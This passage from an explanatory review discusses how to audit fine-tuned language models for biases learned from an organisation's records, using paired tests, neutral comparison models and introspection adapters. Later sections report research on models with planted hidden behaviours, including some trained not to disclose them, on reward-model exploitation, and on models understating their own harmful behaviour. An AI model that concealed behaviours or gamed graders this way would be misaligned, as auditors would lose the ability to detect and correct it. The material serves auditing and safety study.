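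The neutral set should resemble the records in everything except the assumption, including the length and format of the examples, and the auditor should use the same training settings. Another company's fault reports might be suitable, or the auditor can randomly reassign the site names in the department's own reports, which breaks the link between site and decision but keeps nearly everything else. Training on the shuffled reports teaches the model that the site doesn't matter, so it may also remove the 2 points that came from the base model, whereas training on another company's reports probably wouldn't. For a predictive model trained from scratch, the auditor compares training on the real records with training on the shuffled ones.

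The size of the gap also depends on the share of urgent decisions in the neutral set. Suppose that being from Riverside lowers the log odds of "urgent" by 0.2. If a model marks about half of all reports as urgent, this produces a gap of 5 points. If it marks 95% as urgent, the same preference produces a gap of only 1 point, because fewer decisions are close enough to the threshold to change. Fine-tuning can therefore widen a gap just by making the model stricter or more lenient overall.

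The 6 points also have a margin of error. Suppose the 9-point gap comes from 130 flips against Riverside and 40 in its favour, and the 3-point gap from 80 and 50. With *n* pairs, *b* flips one way and *c* the other, the standard error of a gap is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 1.27 points for the first gap and 1.14 for the second. If the two models' flips are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.27² + 1.14²), or 1.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 9.3. This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases. Two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance, so the auditor should train several of each kind if the budget allows.

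### What base models bring with them

The audit of fourteen models by Gao and colleagues illustrates how much the starting model matters. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, but no later model did. GPT-3.5-turbo's successor, GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no measurable gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers think that changes in alignment training explain the reversal, but they did not test this, and their audit included only one model from the earlier generation.

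If a company's past hiring decisions added 3 points in favour of White names to any model trained on them, Llama-3.1-8B would show almost no gap after fine-tuning, because it started 3.01 points in the other direction. An auditor who looked only at the final model would pass it. GPT-3.5-turbo, which started about 2 points in favour of White names, would show a gap of about 5 points.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, traced one such tendency, a preference for younger job applicants, to a stage of training. They asked ten models to choose which of two applicants to interview in 76 occupations, and varied one applicant's graduation year to suggest an age under 35 or over 45. AllenAI, the developer of one of the models, OLMo, publishes copies saved at several stages of training. The copy trained only on general text chose the older applicant 5.1 points less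 often. The gap rose to 10.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. It was 9.4 points after the next stage, which trained the model on preferences, and 9.3 after the last, which used problems with checkable answers.

Supervised fine-tuning is also how an organisation would normally train a model on its own records. If this stage can double an age penalty in a general-purpose model, an auditor can't assume that fine-tuning on neutral data is harmless. It was also the stage in which OLMo improved most at matching applicants' skills to the job, so skipping it would be a poor remedy. OLMo is only one model, but the age penalty grew between the first and final versions of eight of the ten models. In IBM's Granite 4, it rose from zero to 10 points.

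An organisation that started from the finished OLMo assistant would inherit the 9.3-point penalty, not the earlier 5.1, so the auditor needs a copy of the exact version the organisation started from.

Inherited preferences extend beyond race, gender and age. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) swapped the names of companies, countries and politicians in sentences that already contained enough information to determine the answer. Across 16 models, Western companies got more favourable answers, and defence and pharmaceutical firms got less favourable ones. A purchasing department that found the same pattern in its fine-tuned model could easily mistake it for a habit of its own buyers.

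Researchers disagree about whether the base model or the later data matters more. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the instruction data of different models and found that the models largely kept the cognitive biases from their pretraining. But Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, a study from the bank Wells Fargo, found that biases in task-specific data affected classifiers much more than earlier changes to the model did. Even slight changes in how often things occurred together in the fine-tuning data had a significant effect.

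These findings may be compatible. General instruction data probably contains little consistent evidence about any particular bias, whereas a classifier's training data can repeat the same association thousands of times. An organisation's archive of decisions is more like the classifier's data, so a model trained on it has a good chance of learning its assumptions.

A base model's clean result can also be fragile. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or a White person. Approval rates were equal, but the models still carried information about race internally, and it could affect decisions when the researchers reinserted it at an earlier step. They could make a model consistently biased by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters. They also cite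 work in which fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose accidentally removed a model's safeguards. A racial gap could therefore appear after an organisation trains a model on records that contain no racial pattern. The neutral model would probably show the gap too, which is the main reason to pay for training it.

### Learning what the examples only imply

The three-model comparison assumes that a model can learn something its training examples never state. Controlled experiments, in which researchers know the hidden fact because they chose it, show that this happens.

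*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) replaced the names of five large cities with codes such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these and other places. The training data had 5,045 examples for each hidden city. The researchers excluded known cities within 2,000 kilometres, so that no single example would reveal the hidden city, and added noise to the distances. They trained ten models and then asked which city each code stood for. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. The models could also use what they had learned. When asked to choose the usual food of the hidden city from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%.

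Another of their tasks more closely resembles detecting an institutional assumption. The researchers trained each model on individual flips of a biased coin, which landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. No single flip reveals the bias, just as no single fault report reveals that a department distrusts Riverside. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models rarely stated the right figure, but those trained on the 80% coin tended to give "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. From those probabilities alone, the researchers could correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

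The ability had clear limits:

- Models could write out simple functions, such as adding 14, after seeing only inputs and outputs. They struggled with more complicated ones.
- When the researchers mixed two functions together and gave neither a name, models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly. But they did poorly, though better than the baseline, when asked to pick out the two functions from a list.
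- Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, instead of fine-tuning on them, worked worse on every task and essentially failed on three of the five. The researchers did not let the model reason in writing first.

An organisation's unwritten habits have no name in its files, so they resemble the unnamed functions. In that experiment, models acted on a rule much more reliably than they could identify it. The models tested were also old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, so current models can probably infer more.

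Every example in the training data was also relevant to the answer, whereas a real archive is full of unrelated messages about things like parking and lunch. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this difference but point out that varied data might also help a model to generalise.

### Effects that reach beyond the subject of the data

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on others. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known example, emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly much more generally. In the original experiments, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with undisclosed security flaws. The models went on to give harmful advice about matters unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when users in the training data explained that the flawed code was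 for a security class.

That last result suggests that the models learned something about the kind of author who would write such code, as well as how to write it. If so, a firm that fine-tunes a model on its debt-collection letters might find the model harsher when it answers questions about parental leave. An auditor who tests only the task in the training data would miss this. Running some of the paired tests on other tasks the model will do, again with all three models, could reveal it.

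A stranger effect is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment in four steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
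4. They asked the student about its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions and 100 answers to each.

A student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Someone reading those numbers could not have predicted the increase.

The effect can also largely disappear when the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, is removed or changed. Each of the students' training examples began with a system prompt that told the model its name. When the researchers tested the same student without that prompt, wolves appeared in only 12.9% of its answers. In another version, a student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT chose wolves 97.9% of the time with that prompt and 0.9% of the time with one that called it Qwen.

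The method of fine-tuning mattered as well. The researchers used LoRA, a common way to save computing power by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. If *W*₀ is a table of the model's original weights, LoRA leaves it unchanged and learns two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

The rank, *r*, sets the size of the add-on, and α sets how much weight it gets. A liking for cats passed on best at rank 8, and a liking for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. A liking for dolphins never passed on, and the Llama 3.1 model picked up no preferences.

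Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. This may not be the full explanation, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Others have since found stronger versions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports more reliable transfer when researchers alter the teacher's internal activations instead of instructing it in words. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds the effect in models that also process images, where it grows with the amount of training data from the teacher.

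This is a minor risk for most archives, because people wrote them. The risk grows as staff use language models to draft letters and summaries, because a company that trains on those drafts may pass on the drafting model's preferences along with its own. Removing suspicious passages from the records would not reliably prevent this.

The results about prompts and ranks give an auditor another reason to test the fine-tuned model with the exact instructions it receives at work, because a learned preference can vanish under a different system prompt. The neutral model needs the same prompt and the same type and size of add-on. Otherwise, the difference between the two models could come from the training method instead of the records.

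### Two tests with real hospital records

Two studies come closer to an organisation's actual archive, and at first sight they point in opposite directions.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, took SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on notes from the intensive care unit of one Boston hospital. They then had both versions fill in a missing word for the patient's gender in sentences about eight topics, such as diabetes or addiction, and adjusted for how likely each model was to choose that gender regardless of topic. The original model showed a significant gender difference on two topics, and leaned slightly towards women. The model trained on the notes showed a significant difference on seven topics, and leaned towards men on all seven.

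Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned the gender balance of the notes, where men were the majority of patients for most topics. High blood pressure is their clearest example. It is about equally common in men and women, but 55.8% of the patients with it in the notes were men, and the model learned to associate it with men.

Mental illness doesn't fit this explanation. Women made up 51.6% of those patients, yet the model went from associating the topic with women to associating it with men. Something other than the balance within each topic must have contributed. The researchers suggest that the original model may have shown fewer differences because it handled doctors' abbreviations poorly. A neutral model, trained on the same notes with the gender words reassigned at random, would have learned the abbreviations but not which illnesses were more common in women or men.

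Even if the explanation is right, the result mostly concerns who came to the hospital. It says little about what the staff believed.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on a hospital's decisions made it less sensitive to irrelevant facts. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 on about 117,000 descriptions of children arriving at an emergency department, each paired with the urgency level a nurse had assigned. They then added one detail at a time, such as the family's insurance or the patient's race, to 352 real cases. The base model changed its urgency level in 16.02% of these tests, and the fine-tuned model in 5.27%.

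The fine-tuned model could still respond to the additions. When the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, it raised the urgency in every case, while the base model did so in 85.8% of cases.

This is encouraging for the hospital, but it isn't evidence that the nurses had no unstated assumptions or that the model didn't learn them. The researchers did not measure whether the nurses' own decisions depended on insurance or race, so they had no known assumption to look for in the model. A language model also wrote nearly all the training descriptions, and it may have left out incidental details that influenced the nurses. Without a neutral model, nobody can tell whether the improvement came from the nurses' judgement or from practice at giving answers in this format. Training on any large set of triage cases might have made the model steadier.

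There may also be an exception to the average. Adding that the patient had arrived during a busy night or weekend led the base model to choose a less urgent level in 25 of the 352 cases, and the fine-tuned model in 37. Nurses on a crowded shift may well reserve the urgent levels for the sickest children, and the model could have learned this from them. However, adding that the patient had arrived on an ordinary weekday also led the fine-tuned model to choose a less urgent level in 23 cases, so part of the effect may come from adding any sentence. The busy-shift result is also the most striking of about 40 such results, so it could be chance.

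### An experiment on a real archive

Neither hospital study isolates an assumption that staff held and shows that the model learned it from their records. That a model would learn such assumptions from a real archive is therefore an inference from the laboratory experiments with hidden cities and coin flips. The inference is reasonable because training rewards a model for predicting decisions, whatever the reasons behind them. But an assumption in a real archive may be weak, inconsistent between employees or buried among thousands of irrelevant documents, and the experiments provide little evidence of how much of it a model would learn.

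The maintenance department could test this directly.

1. Use policy capturing to measure the assumption in the records before training anything. Suppose staff marked reports from Riverside as urgent 12 points less often than comparable reports from other sites. A local habit like this is a better choice than a familiar prejudice, because the base model is unlikely to share it.
2. Fine-tune one group of models on the real archive, one on the archive with the site names shuffled, and one on another company's reports. Train at least three models in each group.
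3. Add a fourth group in which only half of the site names are shuffled. If the records cause the gap, it should be smaller in this group than in the first.
4. Run the same paired tests on every model, using new reports in the department's normal format. Somebody who doesn't know which model is which should calculate the gaps.
5. Repeat the experiment with the department's emails instead of its decisions, to find out whether ordinary correspondence is enough to pass the assumption on.

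Shuffling names may not be enough for free text, because an engineer's sarcasm about Riverside would remain in the message. The experimenters could instead remove such passages from one copy of the archive. *Echoes of Biases* (2023) makes this kind of comparison for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, using doctors' notes with and without their stigmatising language.

If the gap is 9 points with the real archive and 3 with another company's reports, the model has absorbed about half of the staff's 12-point habit. As a further check, a department that changed its practice at a known date could train separate models on the records from before and after the change. The gap should shrink in the second model if the first learned it from the staff. If both models have the same gap, the auditor should look for another cause, such as a real difference in the machines at Riverside.

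## Asking the model what it has learned

A paired test can confirm that a model marks down fault reports from Riverside, but only if an auditor thinks to test Riverside. Asking the model might be a much faster way to find factors to test. Models often leave influential factors out of their written reasoning, but they may still be able to name them when an auditor asks.

An auditor can question a fine-tuned language model as it stands, or train it to give better reports before questioning it.

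### Reporting preferences that nobody could guess

In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models can sometimes describe tendencies they have learned only from examples. In one case, recounted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned models to make risky decisions. The models were then asked how they would describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, and they answered "Risk-seeking".

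An auditor usually needs more detail than that. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report how much weight they gave to each fact about a case. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers with names such as Macbeth and Thor. Each made one kind of choice, for example between two condos or two refrigerators, and the options always differed in the same five attributes. For every attribute, the researchers drew a weight at random between −100 and +100. The decision-maker then chose whichever option had the higher score:

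score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each *x* is the option's rescaled value on one attribute, such as ceiling height, and each *w* is the weight for that attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, or 5,000 in all. The training data did not include the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues in effect used policy capturing to find out what the models had learned. They had each model make 5,000 new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked each model to imagine making a choice and report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They asked 10 times for each decision-maker, in a new session each time, and averaged the answers. The table gives the correlation between the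 reported weights and the weights the fine-tuned models used.

| Source of the reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model fine-tuned on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Because the weights were random, a model could not reliably guess them from common sense. Most people like high ceilings, so a model that knew nothing about itself could report a positive weight for ceiling height and usually be right about an ordinary buyer, but Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Common sense could still have helped a little, because fine-tuning did not instil the weights perfectly and some of the models' old preferences remained, but the base models' answers show that this contributed little. The models also never made choices and reported weights in the same session, so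 they could not work out their preferences from their own decisions.

A correlation of 0.54 means the model's reports are far from reliable. If both sets of weights followed a bell curve around zero, the model would get the direction of a preference right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.74 it would be right about 76% of the time. People do not do much better. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of human decision-makers was about 0.80.

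For the table's last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The training also seemed to help with reporting preferences the researchers hadn't planted. When GPT-4o chose on behalf of 100 new characters, the correlation between its reports and its measured weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This is less convincing than the main result because a model's ordinary preferences tend to follow common sense, so it might guess them correctly without self-knowledge. Comparing its reports with another model's guesses would have shown how much of the 0.71 correlation required self-knowledge.

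Nobody knows how the models produced accurate reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that they were not guessing, but points out that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the preferences alongside the preferences. The model would then be recalling that fact, not observing how it makes a decision. Plunkett and colleagues also leave this question open. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses the same design, with random preferences, to investigate what happens inside the model.

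An auditor can use an accurate report whichever explanation is right, but a stored description might become outdated when the model changes. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) offers some reassurance. It tested models after training that made them broadly harmful and again after further training that reversed the harm. The models described themselves as more harmful after the first stage and less harmful after the second, which matched the changes in their measured behaviour. The effect was clear in models trained on trivia questions and weaker in models trained on code. However, a model that gives alarming answers to most questions may also do so when asked about itself, so this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than a correct report of Macbeth's taste in ceilings.

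### A model that could not list what it avoided

Plunkett and colleagues named the five attributes in their questions. An auditor looking for an unknown assumption cannot name it, so has to ask the model for a list.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) asked for such a list. Agarwal had Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, write recipes for 900 dishes. Software then replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with fixed substitutes, such as olive oil for butter. Fine-tuning on the edited recipes taught the model to avoid the five ingredients, although nothing in the data mentioned a ban. A second version learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for leaving the ingredients out. The table shows the results for 100 new dishes.

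| Measure | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked what it would use, the model left out all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Asked what a chef would use, it included at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Number of the five it named as ingredients it would avoid | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The untrained model's 0.48 in the bottom row presumably came from naming ingredients that people might avoid. It was not self-knowledge, because that model had no ban to report. After the model learned a ban, it named fewer of the banned ingredients than it had by guessing.

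The second row suggests a reason. The trained models had largely stopped mentioning the five ingredients, even when the question was about a professional chef. A model that has learned not to write "butter" will have trouble writing that it avoids butter. Agarwal tried to fix this by adding 20 examples, about 2% of the training data, in which the model correctly listed all five ingredients. The model still named only 0.16 of the five ingredients on average.

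Agarwal concludes that the model could not list its constraints on request but could answer a direct question about what it would use. Those answers correctly predicted whether an ingredient would appear in the model's recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient. But these figures do not fit the other results and may come from a different version of the model. Garlic appeared in 81% of the recipes used for this comparison, so at least that share broke the ban, whereas the fine-tuned model complied about 90% of the time. Even if Agarwal's conclusion is correct, a model that had simply stopped writing five words would also predict its own recipes well.

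### Answers that describe AI systems in general

The largest test of plain questioning so far had mostly negative results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models from six developers to predict their own behaviour in nine existing evaluations. Six of the models were small or medium-sized, and the other three were leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), which they tested with and without written reasoning.

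One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to an exam question when the user disagrees. The rate varies between subjects such as law and chemistry, so the researchers described the situation for each subject and asked the model how often it would change its answer. They scored the model by correlating its predictions with the measured rates across subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject and scored zero, because its predictions gave no information about which subjects made it more likely to change its answer.

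The researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the first model's behaviour. The table gives the average correlations.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
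| Other models, each about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The first row has the lowest figure in both columns, but it should have the highest if the models had special knowledge of themselves. Averaging the other models' behaviour, without asking any model anything, gave a correlation of 0.53.

One of the nine evaluations, DiscrimEval, is especially relevant to institutional assumptions. It covers 70 kinds of decision, such as loans, jobs and parole, and measures how much more or less often a model favours each demographic group than it favours 40-year-old white men. The models' predictions of their own gaps correlated with the measured gaps at −0.11. Only seven of the twelve model versions behaved consistently enough to score, so the negative value is probably not meaningful, but the result gives no evidence of self-knowledge. The models did have differences to predict, since Blandfort and Pawar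 estimate that up to about three quarters of the reliable variation in this test was specific to each model. The correlation rose to 0.26 when the models saw the exact test questions, and was also 0.26 when they answered about AI agents in general.

The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In a follow-up test of wording, 72% of the answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that "would you" prompts a model to state a policy, such as "I would not", whereas a question about AI systems in general prompts it to give an estimate. The maintenance department's model might similarly repeat its instructions and answer that it assesses every report on its merits.

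The researchers tried several ways to get more accurate self-reports from the models. Promising anonymity did not help, and neither did a survey technique in which the model reports only how many items on a list apply to it. Describing the measurement in more detail made models more likely to deny behaviour that sounded bad. Asking which of two situations was more likely to trigger the behaviour worked better, with an average correlation of 0.22. The leading models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour from a description, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

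Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model's behaviour before the training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other evaluations.

### Which results apply to an organisation's model

Plunkett and colleagues found that models could report what they had learned, while Blandfort and Pawar found almost no self-knowledge. These results are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. Plunkett and colleagues had just taught their models a set of consistent preferences, and asked about each one by name. Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked finished models how often they would do something across many situations, and nobody had trained those models on a clear set of examples about that behaviour.

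A model fine-tuned on an organisation's decisions learns more like the Macbeth models did. It is trained on many decisions of one kind, and the base model would have had no reason to share a local habit such as distrust of Riverside. But staff are less consistent than a formula, so a weak habit in a noisy archive will probably produce a weaker self-report than 50 perfectly consistent choices did. An auditor who already suspects a bias against Riverside will get a better answer from a paired test than from asking the model about Riverside by name.

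Questions are therefore most useful when the auditor has no specific assumption to test for, and Agarwal's experiment is the closest to that situation. Its model was small and its constraint was unusual, because obeying it meant not writing certain words, but many organisations do have similar constraints. For example, the lender's refusal letters never mention job changes, so a model fine-tuned on them may give the same incomplete explanations when an auditor asks how it decides. The maintenance model has learned only to answer "urgent" or "routine" and has not learned to give such explanations. Plunkett and colleagues' models were also trained on choices without explanations.

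Blandfort and Pawar's study applies most directly to tendencies the organisation's model inherited from the base model, including most demographic ones. It gives an auditor good reason to ignore a model's assurance that it treats all groups alike.

### Controls on a self-report

An answer that sounds right may be a guess, so an auditor needs to compare it with answers from sources that could not have known the answer. Blandfort and Pawar found that most of their encouraging correlations failed at least one check of this kind. Four controls are useful for an organisation's model.

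- **The base model's answer.** If the base model gives the same answer to the same question, the answer is not evidence of anything learned from the organisation's data.
- **A generic subject.** The auditor asks the fine-tuned model what a typical AI system would do with the same cases. If the answer doesn't change, the model may be describing AI systems in general.
- **Other models' answers.** Models that never trained on the organisation's records answer the question about themselves. The best choice is the neutral model from the three-model comparison.
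- **A fresh measurement of behaviour.** The auditor compares the answer with paired tests on the same version of the model, using the same system prompt. Any further training makes old measurements unreliable.

An auditor could ask the model to rate how much a factor counts for or against a case, on a scale from −100 to +100. The table shows hypothetical answers about job changes at the lender and about Riverside at the maintenance department.

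| Who answers, and about whom | Recent job change | Report from Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, about itself | −40 | −30 |
| Fine-tuned model, about AI systems in general | −38 | −3 |
| Base model, about itself | −35 | 0 |
| Neutral model, about itself | −36 | −2 |

The lender's model gives the stronger answer, but every other source gives nearly the same answer, so it is almost no evidence of what the model learned from the loan officers. The model may still have learned their habit, and the auditor would need the three-model comparison to find out. The answer about Riverside passes the first three controls and is worth a paired test.

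The generic question can also lead the auditor to reject a true report. If the maintenance model learned that Riverside exaggerates its faults, it may treat this as a fact about the world and predict that any sensible AI system would discount Riverside's reports. Both of its answers would then be about −30. Agarwal's models changed their answers about chefs in much the same way. The auditor should not dismiss a claim based on the generic question alone if the base model and the neutral model both answer differently.

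### Training an adapter to make models report

Plunkett and colleagues improved self-reports by training a model on correct reports about itself. An auditor can't do this for an unknown assumption, because nobody knows what the correct report is. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training an adapter on other models whose learned behaviour is known. An introspection adapter is a small add-on to a model's weights, trained to make fine-tuned versions of that model describe what they learned.

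They built it in four steps:

1. They took a base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned hundreds of separate copies, each with a planted behaviour. One copy played down fire risks, for example, and another always chose the cheapest home.
2. For each copy, they wrote questions such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, together with answers that correctly described the planted behaviour in the first person.
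3. They trained a single adapter on all the copies at once. The adapter could not memorise one description, because the right answer to the same question depended on which copy it was attached to.
4. They had the adapter answer questions about copies it had not trained on, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Further training then taught the adapter to prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones, using a method called direct preference optimisation.

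The loss in the third step is:

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

Here *M* is the base model, Δᵢ is the change that planted behaviour *i* in one copy, *A* is the adapter, and *y* is the description that correctly answers question *x*. The formula is the ordinary loss for predicting text, averaged over all copies and questions. Training changes only *A*, so the adapter has to learn to put the contents of Δᵢ into words. An auditor can then attach the same adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same base model.

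Shenoy and colleagues tested this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models whose developers had planted behaviours in them and trained them not to disclose those behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, the agent made at least one correct guess 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. When the researchers used the adapter to question the models without an agent, they got a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56.

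The adapter was also tested on a model trained to exploit the flaws of a reward model, an automated grader. The trained model had 52 separate habits, all of which served the goal of getting high scores from the grader. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never mentioned the goal. Similarly, the maintenance department's model might report that it marks Riverside's reports as routine and asks Riverside for extra photographs, without stating that Riverside exaggerates. The auditor would have to infer the belief from the habits. This may be acceptable, since paired tests can confirm the habits but not the belief.

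The adapter's main weakness is false reports. It tends to describe some of the behaviours it was trained on even when the model lacks them, and this is worst with the base model. Its training examples also affect what it finds. In one comparison, including a large group of harmless behaviours in the training data reduced correct reports of harmful ones from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter became biased towards harmless answers. Nobody appears to have built an adapter trained on planted assumptions about sites, customers and suppliers, though it would probably suit an organisation better than one trained on sabotage and odd verbal habits.

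Such an adapter would also be better at finding behaviour that fine-tuning added than behaviour the base model already had. For two planted behaviours, correct reports fell from 22% to 8% and from 26% to 10% when the behaviour was already present in the base model during the adapter's training. This is partly an advantage in an audit of organisational data, which aims to find what the data added. A bigger obstacle is the cost of fine-tuning hundreds of models before the first audit, for an adapter that works only with versions of one base model. A provider that hosts many companies' fine-tuned models could spread that cost, but a single company would struggle to justify it.

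### Changes that nobody planted

The models in these tests all had a planted behaviour, but organisations don't set out to teach their models assumptions. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, many of them for unrelated purposes. They measured how each model's willingness to help with 13 kinds of harmful request, such as fraud or cyberattacks, differed from its base model's. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither.

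Without an adapter, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B that had not been used to train the adapters answered this question correctly 12.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing among the three options. A score that low suggests a systematic error, such as giving the same answer whatever had happened.

An ordinary adapter raised the figure to 71.6%, a modest gain over the 64.6% baseline of always giving the most common answer. When both the models and the kinds of request were new to the adapter, it scored 47.0%, slightly below the baseline of 48.4%. A modified adapter, which processes the base model's activations separately from the changes made by fine-tuning, reached 56.3%. With a second base model, Gemma 3 12B, even the modified adapter barely beat the baseline, at 51.9% against 51.0%. A simple classifier that read the models' activations did about as well as the adapters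 overall, but it could not describe the change in words.

These results match an organisation's case more closely than the tests with planted behaviours do, and they are much less impressive. The task was also easier in one respect, because the question named the kind of request. An auditor looking for an unwritten belief about Riverside would not have that help.

### An adapter trained on the audited model's own data

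In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train an adapter using only the audited model, its fine-tuning data and some general material, so it does not need hundreds of other models.

The method begins with the model's activations. The researchers run up to 500 of the model's training prompts through it, then the same number of ordinary prompts, and record the activations just before each answer begins. The average difference gives a direction, *v*, which should represent what is special about the model's behaviour on its training data:

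v = (1/N) Σ [h(Pᵢ) − h(Nᵢ)]

Here h(Pᵢ) is the list of activations for a training prompt and h(Nᵢ) is the list for an ordinary one. The adapter then trains on general questions about the model's behaviour, with a loss that has three parts:

L = L_text + λ₁L_align + λ₂L_describe

The first part keeps the answers fluent. The second penalises the adapter when the activations during an answer have too low a cosine similarity to *v*, so that the learned behaviour stays active while the model talks about itself. On its own, this penalty could make the model perform the behaviour instead of reporting it, for instance by answering in French when it should say that it sometimes switches to French. The third part discourages that. The two λs balance the three parts, and the self-reports collapsed when the researchers removed any one part.

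Kutsyk and Zieliński compared their adapter with the one released by Shenoy and colleagues on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a planted behaviour, such as putting poisonous ingredients in fish recipes, and the eighth was a control with none. The researchers asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the target behaviour.

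| Measure | Shenoy and colleagues' adapter | Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of questions with a hit | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Share of all answers that confidently described a wrong behaviour | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The older adapter's results were erratic. Its hit rate was 100% for a model that inserted French phrases into English answers and zero for one that switched to French entirely. When it missed a behaviour completely, nearly all of its answers confidently described a different one.

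The newer adapter also found something in all seven models with a planted behaviour, but its average of 0.66 needs some care because it includes an eighth model, whose "target" was a harmless tendency to give thorough answers. That model reported the tendency for 55% of the questions without any adapter.

The claim that the method "roughly halves" false reports is also overstated, and it relies on a language model's classification of the answers. When six independent raters labelled answers, the older adapter's rate of false reports was between 1.3 and 1.7 times the newer one's, which means a reduction of about 23–41%. All six raters found fewer false reports with the newer adapter, so it is fairly safe to conclude that there was some improvement. Some of the remaining false reports may come from the training questions, whose answers begin with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might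 find unusual". A model trained to continue that sentence will usually report something, even when there is nothing unusual.

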